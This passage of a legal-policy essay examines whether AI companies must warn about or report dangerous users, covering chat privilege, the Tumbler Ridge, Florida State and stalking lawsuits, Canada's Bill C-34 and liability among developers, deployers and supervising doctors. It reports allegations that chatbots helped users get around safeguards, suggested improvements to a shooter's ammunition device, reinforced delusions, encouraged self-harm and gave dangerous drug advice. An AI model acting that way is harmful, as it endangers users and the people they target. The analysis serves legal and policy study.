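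If a company must report only what it finds, it can avoid reporting by looking less. Under Lior's proposal, it could dismiss its reviewers and never trigger the duty. She recognizes the danger but expects courts to reject deliberate blindness now that the risk is well known. Reports of child abuse material give some reason for concern. In 2023 Apple filed 267, while Facebook filed more than 17 million. The gap shows how much the number of reports depends on how hard a company looks, though it doesn't show that Apple was avoiding its duty, because the two companies run very different services.

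A duty to warn that requires monitoring invites the objections from Geist and Zadig, while one that doesn't rewards companies that stop monitoring. Making companies publish how many chats they flag, review and report would be a reasonable compromise, because regulators and customers could at least see when a company had cut back on monitoring.

### Should AI chats be privileged?

A legal privilege lets people keep certain communications out of court, such as what they tell a therapist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege" because users confide in AI much as they do in doctors and lawyers, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*. Chats have already become evidence in at least 12 American cases in two years, according to a Washington Post count cited in Racovsky's *ChatGPT como testigo* (2026).

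A privilege and a duty to warn can coexist, as they do for therapists. In *United States v. Chase* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a psychiatrist's warning to the authorities about a patient's threats did not justify letting her testify about them at his criminal trial. Because warnings prevent harm and testimony helps to punish it, a legislature could require warnings while forbidding testimony.

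Judges have not recognized a privilege of this kind for AI. In Judge Rakoff's February 2026 case, *United States v. Heppner*, the defendant was a company executive facing fraud charges who had used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his defense. Rakoff (2026) relied on the lack of a licensed professional and on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to disclose chats to third parties, including government regulators, so the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Rakoff suggested the answer might have been different if the defendant's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

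Other courts have protected chats under a separate rule for "work product," the material people prepare for a lawsuit. The Michigan ruling that treated AI programs as tools was one of them, because using a tool does not reveal anything to an opponent, according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. Three more followed:

- In Colorado, a federal court protected the AI documents of someone without a lawyer, who was both party and advocate, as Bean, Kinney & Korman's *AI Discovery After Heppner* explains.
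- In Texas, a business court sided with the Michigan and Colorado rulings against Rakoff's, but made the company disclose the evidence it had shared with ChatGPT, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026).
- In New York, a state judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a user's chats, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

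None of these rulings would protect a threat against a neighbor, because the user doesn't write it to prepare for a lawsuit.

In *Against an AI Privilege*, an essay Rakoff quoted, Robbins argues that privileges protect relationships with people who owe duties, including a therapist's duty to warn, rather than useful conversations in general. He also fears that a privilege would mainly protect AI companies from scrutiny. OpenAI's position in court makes it harder to promise users secrecy. In August 2026, the company argued that a user suing over privacy had agreed that her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties," according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

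Supporters could present a privilege as compensation for a duty to warn, since it would keep everything except a serious threat out of court. But a privilege doesn't stop a company from reading or reporting a chat, so it would do little for someone who fears a visit from the police. It could also make the duty harder to enforce. Privileges normally belong to the person who confided, so a user who shot someone might be able to keep the victim's family from getting the chats they need to prove what the company knew.

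Robbins would instead have legislatures limit how long companies keep sensitive chats and what they use them for, with a narrow exception for emergency disclosure under a judge's supervision. This fits a duty to warn better, because it protects ordinary users from the company as well as from the courts. For an imminent threat, the judge would probably have to review the disclosure afterward, since the attack could happen before a judge approved it.

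## The lawsuits and laws on reporting dangerous users

Victims of several attacks have sued AI companies for failing to act on what a user wrote to a chatbot. How much the companies knew beforehand varies widely between cases. OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack and decided not to call the police. In the Florida State University case, it is possible that no employee saw the chats before the shooting.

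### From the ban to the shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Employees considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account. OpenAI later wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

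OpenAI described its policy about two months after the ban, in a blog post about mental health. According to Al-Sibai, a reporter at the technology site Futurism, OpenAI wrote that if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others," the company "may refer it to law enforcement." So OpenAI had not promised to report even an imminent threat.

Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) named the shooter, according to a statement by its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, in *OpenAI bows to Canadian pressure over Tumbler Ridge shooting failures* (2026). The company then shared the account with the police.

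On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that spring to say he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

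### What OpenAI has admitted

Dozens of victims and relatives sued OpenAI for negligence in federal court in California. British Columbia's government filed its own suit there on September 21, 2026. It mainly alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI replied with a statement of sympathy that did not address the allegation.

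| OpenAI has acknowledged | The plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|
| Its software flagged the account, and people reviewed it | The reviewers recommended telling the RCMP |
| It banned the account and did not tell the police | Leaders overruled the reviewers |
| The shooter opened a second account | OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and it did not enforce them |
| It would refer the same account today | One phone call could have prevented the shooting |

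If the allegation about the leaders is true, OpenAI's own staff recognized the danger, so the lack of professional standards for people who review chats matters less. That recognition might have met even Justice Mosk's narrower test, which would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence. But the families would still need a special relationship between OpenAI and the shooter, or some other basis for a duty.

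The families would also have to show that a call to the police would have made a difference. The police already knew about the shooter's mental health crises and about guns in the home, so OpenAI can argue that a call would not have led officers to act differently. The families can reply that her chats about gun violence would have changed how officers saw those facts, but neither side can easily prove its argument.

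O'Leary's admission that OpenAI would now refer the account may help the families less than it seems. American federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs prove negligence by citing improvements a defendant made after an injury, because companies might be afraid to make them. But that rule doesn't cover improvements made before the injury. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that OpenAI had been refining its criteria for "several months" by late February, and Global News could not get the company to say when the changes took effect. If OpenAI relaxed its criteria before the shooting on February 10, the families could ask why it didn't apply them to accounts it had already banned.

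### California or British Columbia?

In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the families' lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It said that the shooting involves the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, responded that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report.

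Both points are fair, since most of the evidence about whether a call would have helped is in Canada and most of the evidence about why nobody made one is in California. The province's decision to sue in California also weakens OpenAI's claim to be respecting the province's interests.

The choice of court could greatly affect what the case is worth. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978, and the cap is now roughly C$500,000. British Columbia also keeps apologies out of evidence in civil cases even if they admit fault, so Altman's letter would be of little use to the families there.

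A move would also leave Canadian judges to decide whether there is a duty to warn, and they have less precedent to build on than judges in California. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist reveal a client's plan to attack sex workers, although their conversation would normally have stayed secret because the client's lawyer had hired the psychiatrist. The Court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the danger was death or serious injury, and whether it was imminent. The decision did not make anyone liable for failing to warn.

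In September, the privacy commissioner of British Columbia, where OpenAI wants the trials held, ordered the company to produce records on its policies and its software's interactions with the shooter. OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). OpenAI may have good legal grounds, but the challenge is in tension with its argument that evidence is easier to obtain in the province.

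### The ruling on the chat logs

On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's chats secret. She ordered their release on December 8, apart from conversations about weapons and explosives, which the two sides must discuss further. The Canadian Press reports that she considered a blanket request for secrecy "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published much of the material.

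OpenAI cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute limiting when communications providers may disclose messages, but the judge found that it had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. The ruling concerned secrecy in a lawsuit, so it doesn't settle what companies may tell the police, but it makes it harder for a company to cite the act as its reason for not telling them.

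The chats could show whether Van Rootselaar named anyone she wanted to hurt. If she described shootings only in general terms, even a California therapist might have avoided liability for saying nothing, because the state's statute requires an identifiable victim.

They may also shift the case from whether OpenAI should have warned someone to whether ChatGPT helped the shooter. Mother Jones, relying on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made and later suggested improvements. It also reported that the chatbot told her how to get around its safeguards. If that is right, the families could argue that ChatGPT helped her without having to show a special relationship.

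### The Florida State shooting

On April 17, 2025, Phoenix Ikner killed two people and injured others at Florida State University. Madison Askins, a bystander he shot, sued OpenAI in July 2026. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) describes in unusual detail what Ikner allegedly wrote.

Over several months he told ChatGPT that he was lonely, depressed and bullied, and discussed earlier school shootings with it. He uploaded photos of his guns. He asked how many deaths a school shooting needed to get national attention. He also asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT told him weekday lunchtime. He attacked the union at about noon on a Thursday.

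Askins argues that Ikner's messages to ChatGPT, taken together, were an unmistakable warning, and that a chatbot that remembers past conversations should have connected them and alerted a human. She doesn't allege that he told ChatGPT outright what he was going to do. Any one of his questions could have come from a journalist or a worried student. The combination is much more alarming, though the pattern is easier to see for people who already know what happened.

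OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn. The first argument is much stronger here than at Tumbler Ridge, because Askins says the chats never reached a reviewer. A court that accepted it could dismiss the failure-to-warn claim without deciding what a company owes once its employees have read a threat. Askins also claims that ChatGPT assisted the attack, and OpenAI would need a different defense against that claim.

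### Thirty-eight flags at Google

In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father is suing over the death of his son Jonathan, who used Google's chatbot Gemini. According to the complaint, Gemini drew him into a delusion and sent him, armed with knives, to a site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck. The truck never came, and he killed himself a few days later. Google has said that Gemini told him it was AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

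The complaint also alleges that Google's system flagged his account 38 times in five weeks and that nobody stepped in. That is more than OpenAI's software allegedly detected about Ikner but less than its reviewers knew about Van Rootselaar. The number alone doesn't prove that Google should have recognized a danger to others, because that also depends on what triggered the flags and how many harmless users get just as many. Only Google can easily check. If few harmless users do, 38 flags would be a good reason for a person to review the account.

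### The stalking case

In *Doe v. OpenAI*, an anonymous woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and encouraged him to send her death threats. She says it also wrote false clinical reports calling her dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

OpenAI's software flagged the man's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut it down. A human reviewer restored it the next day, although the chats included the names of people he was targeting. The woman says she also reported the abuse to OpenAI, which did nothing. In January police arrested him on charges that included bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, and the state later released him from a mental health facility because of a procedural failure.

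OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, 2026, when it first learned of the situation. The woman sued the next day. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the company to give her lawyers the chats and to keep the account blocked until a hearing on May 6.

Her allegations fit Tarasoff better than the other cases do in one respect, because the man's targets were identifiable. But a warning would have helped her little because she already knew he was dangerous. Blocking the account was more useful, and a company can do it without judging whether a threat is serious enough to report to the police. The judge issued an emergency order to preserve a suspension that OpenAI had already made. He didn't decide whether the company should have acted sooner.

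| Case | What the company allegedly knew | What it allegedly did | Identifiable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Reviewers considered the account | Banned it without telling the police | Not yet clear |
| San Francisco stalking case | A reviewer saw the account, and the victim complained | Restored the account | Yes |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | Software flagged the account 38 times | Did not intervene | Unclear |
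| Florida State | No reviewer saw the chats | Did not intervene | A campus, but no named person |

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI company has a duty to warn or protect the people a user threatens. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* describes OpenAI's duty to report under current law as uncertain. The Tumbler Ridge cases are the best test of the duty because OpenAI's knowledge is hardest to dispute in them, but they may leave California's courts before a judge rules on the question.

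### What companies say they report

OpenAI described its policy differently after the shooting. The 2025 version required an imminent threat before the company would report a user. In the February 2026 letter, O'Leary wrote that the criteria were now more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioral experts would help assess difficult cases.

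This is a substantial change, because people who plan violence have little reason to give a chatbot a date, and a reviewer who waits for one will miss many of them. The new protocol will also catch more people who were never going to hurt anyone. In a passage quoted by The Logic, OpenAI said the protocol would have caught the June 2025 account, but the company has not said how many other accounts it would catch.

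The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of users who return after a ban, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures in response to Canada* (2026). The second promise addresses a clear failure at Tumbler Ridge. If the company bans a dangerous user without reporting them, the user has a reason to open a new account, and the company then loses track of them.

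In March, Solomon also asked Altman to have every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year reassessed for referral to the RCMP, as Osman reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026). The request was sensible because a looser threshold does nothing about people whom reviewers cleared under the old one.

In April OpenAI published a fuller statement, *Our commitment to community safety*. When the company bans someone for violence, it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI refers cases to law enforcement "when appropriate," so outsiders can't tell whether not reporting a particular user broke the policy.

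A separate policy applies when the police approach the company. Under rules in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2025) discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic's privacy policy likewise allows it to give chats to government regulators, as Judge Rakoff noted in the *Heppner* case. Such permission protects the company if it reports, but doesn't commit it to reporting anything.

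O'Leary promised transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police, but the company doesn't appear to have published how many users it has referred for threats of violence. It does publish figures for child sexual abuse material, which it reported about 75,000 times in the first half of 2025. If it published similar figures for threats, along with the number of flags and human reviews, the public could see whether the February changes had much effect.

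### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026, four months after the shooting. The bill covers chatbots, though most of the public debate is about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

Canada's Bill C-34 defines a chatbot service broadly, including AI that people can use to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapeutic support (quoted in Sookman, 2026). Because the definition depends on what the software can do rather than how a company sells it, ChatGPT would probably fit. The bill applies only to services above a certain number of users, which the government has not yet set.

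The bill requires a chatbot to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or to seriously injure or kill someone else. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that the service must have a human available at that moment, so referring the user to another chatbot would not satisfy the rule.

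Companies would also have to publish a safety plan. It must disclose their criteria for telling the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person, "if any exist," according to an Epoch Times article by Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group that opposes the bill. Under a literal reading, a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. Companies might be too embarrassed to do that, and a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would put more pressure on them. The commission would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

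Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and higher fines for the most serious offenses. The bill gives victims no new right to sue, but they could still sue for negligence, and Canadian courts can treat breaking a statute as evidence of carelessness.

If the bill had been law in June 2025, it might have changed what ChatGPT did more than what OpenAI's leaders did. The chatbot would have had to break off the conversation and suggest a human counselor if Van Rootselaar expressed an intention to kill. OpenAI would have had to publish its threshold for reporting users, but it could still have applied that threshold and decided not to report. A guideline from the Commission might have favored reporting, but the bill itself would not have required it.

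Neilson argues that vague duties and large penalties will lead companies to monitor every chat and send false alarms to the police. The government says services would not have to search proactively for all harmful content. But the crisis rule does require some automatic monitoring, because a chatbot cannot interrupt a threat that its software has not detected. The rule does not require an employee to read the chat or tell anyone about it.

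The bill is before the heritage committee of the House of Commons. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so the bill will probably pass the House in some form, but it must also pass the Senate.

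Even then, it would take effect slowly. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reports that a Conservative member told the House that the government estimates the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to begin its work. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) adds that the Commission must publish draft regulations for comment before adopting them. The guidelines on notifying the RCMP are therefore unlikely before 2028.

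### Crisis rules in California and New York

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect users' suicidal thoughts and refer those users to a crisis service, such as the 988 line. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish it on their websites, and refer suicidal users to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they made these referrals. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

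Neither law requires a company to act on a threat to someone else. If a user writes that they want to hurt their neighbor, the company has no duty under either law to warn or protect the neighbor, whereas Tarasoff can require a therapist to protect someone a patient threatens.

| Rule | What must happen after the threat to the neighbor | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Tarasoff | A therapist must take reasonable steps to protect the neighbor | The neighbor can sue if the patient attacks |
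| Bill C-34 | The chatbot must stop and direct the user to a human crisis service | The Commission can penalize the company |
| California's SB 243 | Nothing, unless the user also mentions suicide or self-harm | No violation |
| New York's companion law | Nothing, unless the user also mentions suicide or self-harm | No violation |

Unlike Tarasoff, the crisis rules don't depend on a special relationship or an identifiable victim. But they protect a potential victim only if the user accepts help. Someone who has carefully planned an attack can ignore the crisis line that someone in despair may well call.

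No American state appears to have passed a law that makes AI companies report users' threats to the police, and neither house of Congress has passed a bill to require it. Under the California proposal, a chatbot would stop after a second threat within 72 hours. The proposal goes further than SB 243 because it covers threats to others and has a person decide whether to report them, though that person could still have decided not to. At Tumbler Ridge, people had already reviewed the case, so a law requiring human review would have changed the outcome only if it also specified when reviewers had to report.

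## Who should answer: developer, deployer or supervising professional

Suppose a clinic gives patients a chatbot that helps them come off benzodiazepines. The chatbot runs on a model the clinic rents from a developer, and a doctor at the clinic has to approve each tapering schedule. The chatbot drafts a schedule that is far too fast for a patient with a history of seizures. The doctor approves it along with sixty others, and the patient has a seizure while driving.

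The patient can sue the developer, the clinic and the doctor together and ask a jury to divide the blame. In California, any of them that the jury finds negligent may have to pay all the medical bills and lost wages, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If the patient had asked ChatGPT instead, there would have been no clinic or doctor to sue, only OpenAI. Most lawsuits so far involve people who used a chatbot directly, so courts have addressed developers' liability much more than anyone else's.

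### What only the developer can fix

A clinic can stop using a model and a doctor can reject its answers, but only the developer can retrain it, and one fix reaches every clinic. The developer may also hear about failures from all its customers, while a clinic that has seen one seizure may attribute it to chance.

Product liability suits this situation. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries the product causes, even if the maker was careful. Buyers usually can't inspect the design, and the maker can spread the cost over all its sales.

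However, a developer knows little about any one patient and may not know how a clinic is using its model. If developers had to pay for every bad outcome, they might make their models refuse medical questions, which would hurt people who have no doctor to ask. Holding developers strictly liable would also be legally difficult, because strict liability covers products and courts have typically treated software as a service, according to Ayanian in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

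### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also with one that posed as a licensed therapist. His parents took him to a human therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. Setzer killed himself in February 2024, moments after talking with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

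In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead, assuming, as she had to at that stage, that the allegations were true. She held that the app was a product as far as the claims concerned defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Garcia could therefore use product liability to sue over characters that insisted they were real people, but not over the opinions a character expressed.

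That distinction is hard to apply to professional advice, because a bad tapering schedule consists of words. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher strictly liable for *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. But the judges contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. They suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product too.

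The clinic's patient could use that suggestion to argue that the chatbot's design was flawed because it could issue a schedule without asking about seizures. Someone who got one wrong answer from an otherwise reliable chatbot would have a weaker product claim and might have to prove negligence instead.

Google was a defendant although it didn't run the app. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable for the finished product if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the founders first built the underlying model at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. Conway found these allegations sufficient. She also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm, because Google's staff had allegedly warned about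 the dangers of its models.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the judge could not consider any steps Google had taken since the warnings. The same limit applies to any motion to dismiss, which is a good reason not to read the ruling as a finding that Google did something wrong.

A court could apply the component rule to the clinic's chatbot. A developer that only sells access to a general model resembles a company that sells ordinary parts. But if the developer's engineers helped the clinic adapt the model for tapering, the developer has taken part in the design. The rule also affects whether victims get paid, because a start-up may be unable to pay a large judgment, while a component maker as large as Google almost certainly could.

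Judge Conway wasn't ready to treat the chatbot's output as speech, so the First Amendment did not stop the case. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis of the issue "cursory" and argues that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

No appeals court will resolve that disagreement in Garcia's case. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the terms or reopen it, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026). The companies also agreed to settle other families' suits, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). The terms are largely secret but reportedly include new safety features for users under 18, according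 to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026).

Other plaintiffs rely on the Garcia ruling, but it is a trial judge's ruling on untested allegations and doesn't bind any other court. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that supported Garcia, called it "a tidal shift for AI developers."

### The San Francisco suits over users' deaths

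The next rulings on developers will probably come from San Francisco. In February 2026 the city's Superior Court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information on how to harm themselves. Of the eight cases described in the motion to coordinate the suits, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Microsoft is also a defendant, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

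By December there were 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His father says the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized death. He also says it did not end the conversation or alert anyone when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.

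OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so strict liability doesn't apply. The families reply that the company chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and that such choices are design defects. If ChatGPT is a product, California law gives the families two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, as the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine argue. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and OpenAI then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

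If ChatGPT is a service, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that OpenAI was careless, which is harder but not hopeless. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Under either theory, the families must also show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in each death, and OpenAI can point to illness, isolation and other contributing causes.

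Another suit that the families' lawyers have filed against OpenAI involves something closer to professional advice. Sam Nelson died in 2025 after combining Xanax (a benzodiazepine) with alcohol and kratom (a plant-based drug). Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death* reports that, according to the suit, ChatGPT had advised taking Xanax for the nausea that kratom caused. A pharmacist who gave that advice could lose their license, but when ChatGPT gives it, only the developer can answer for it.

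State governments are also suing the developer. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general accused OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds. Their examples include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Counting Florida's suit from June, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, and they may disagree.

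### The Soelberg case

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly confirmed his belief that his mother was trying to kill him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco, and his estate sued in federal court there.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because it was so similar to the mother's. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He decided only that both cases could go on at once and didn't rule on whether OpenAI was liable. *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*, a page by Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, accurately lists this as a denied motion to dismiss, but readers could mistake that for a ruling on liability.

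His reasons still bear on what a developer has to answer for. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as writing that a failure to warn depends on which risk the company knew about. OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT could lead a delusional user to suicide without knowing that it could lead one to attack a relative. The son's estate could then win on that claim while the mother's lost. That would be harsh, because the mother, Adams, had no chance to read a warning or stop using the product. Like Nippon Life, which is suing OpenAI over a user's court filings, she was not part of the user's conversation with ChatGPT.

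### The deployer's choice of use and users

A deployer decides what the chatbot is for and who may use it. The clinic knew that its patients were coming off benzodiazepines and could have kept anyone with a history of seizures out of the program. It could also have tested the chatbot on old cases. The developer could not have done either without the clinic's records.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held a deployer responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$800. It did not matter who had written the software, because the airline had put it on its website.

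The argument is weaker when a deployer cannot see changes to the product. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American nonprofit, shut down its chatbot Tessa after it gave dieting tips to people with eating disorders. The association said the company running the software had added generative AI without the association's approval. The company said the upgrade was part of their contract. Either way, the system that gave the tips was different from the one people had approved.

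Deployers also vary in size. A hospital chain can hire people to test a model every month, but a clinic with three doctors can do little more than read the developer's documents. It would be fairer to hold the clinic responsible for which patients it enrolled than for how the model reasons.

### The professional who signs

Malpractice law already holds the license holder responsible. A doctor must practice with the skill of a competent colleague, and using software doesn't lower that standard. If the doctor is an employee, the clinic usually has to pay too.

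Professional bodies have applied the same principle to AI. In a 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association said lawyers must understand the limits of the AI tools they use and check the output as much as the tool and task require. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, advised the same year that physicians remain responsible for the care they give with AI and should be ready to explain why if they depart from the software's recommendation. Disciplinary bodies can use both documents when they decide whether someone behaved properly, though neither is a statute.

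Holding the supervising professional responsible makes sense where the professional can easily find the mistake. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could have found this out in minutes by looking up the citations.

The doctor at the clinic was in a harder position. If the chatbot never asked about seizures and the summary didn't mention them, the schedule would have looked fine. Professionals often miss AI errors even when the evidence is in front of them, and this doctor had sixty other schedules to approve. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. If a board disciplines the doctor, other doctors may learn to read more carefully, but that doesn't make the chatbot ask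 about seizures.

Developers may also try to shift responsibility to the doctor. Drug makers in most states can satisfy their duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor can weigh the warning for that patient. An AI developer could argue for the same rule, but it would be fair only if the developer had told the doctor something specific enough to act on, such as how often the model overlooks seizures, and not just that AI makes mistakes.

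A doctor who had the patient's chart open and didn't look at it should answer for that. Blaming a doctor for a question the software left out is much harder to justify, unless the doctor had agreed to approve schedules faster than anyone could check them.

### The user who writes a "doctor"

On sites such as Character.AI, an ordinary user may have created the character that gives the advice. This may be true of "Emilie," the supposed psychiatrist in Pennsylvania's complaint.

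The user who created the character could in theory be held responsible for presenting it as a doctor, but creators are often anonymous and unpaid, and they write very little of what the character later tells people. Garcia alleged that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, and Conway accepted this for the purposes of her ruling. She also let Garcia's deceptive practices claim proceed, partly because of characters labeled "Psychologist" and "Therapist."

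The company should answer first because it can search its site for such labels far more easily than anyone can track down the creators. A creator who publishes a fake doctor to take people's money is committing fraud and deserves no protection. Someone who makes a doctor character for private use deceives nobody else, and if they follow its advice and get hurt, a jury can reduce their damages for their own carelessness.

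### How contracts and insurance move the bill

Companies allocate responsibility through their usage policies without waiting for courts to do it. The policies OpenAI published on October 29, 2025 prohibited using ChatGPT for tailored professional advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Some news outlets took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, but OpenAI said the rule wasn't new and the model's behavior hadn't changed.

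A user who asks ChatGPT for a tapering schedule may be breaking OpenAI's policy even though ChatGPT answers. OpenAI can argue that the user misused the product. But a maker generally has to design for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI knows how many people ask ChatGPT about money. A warning usually doesn't excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have designed out. The policy would be a stronger defense if ChatGPT refused requests that violate it.

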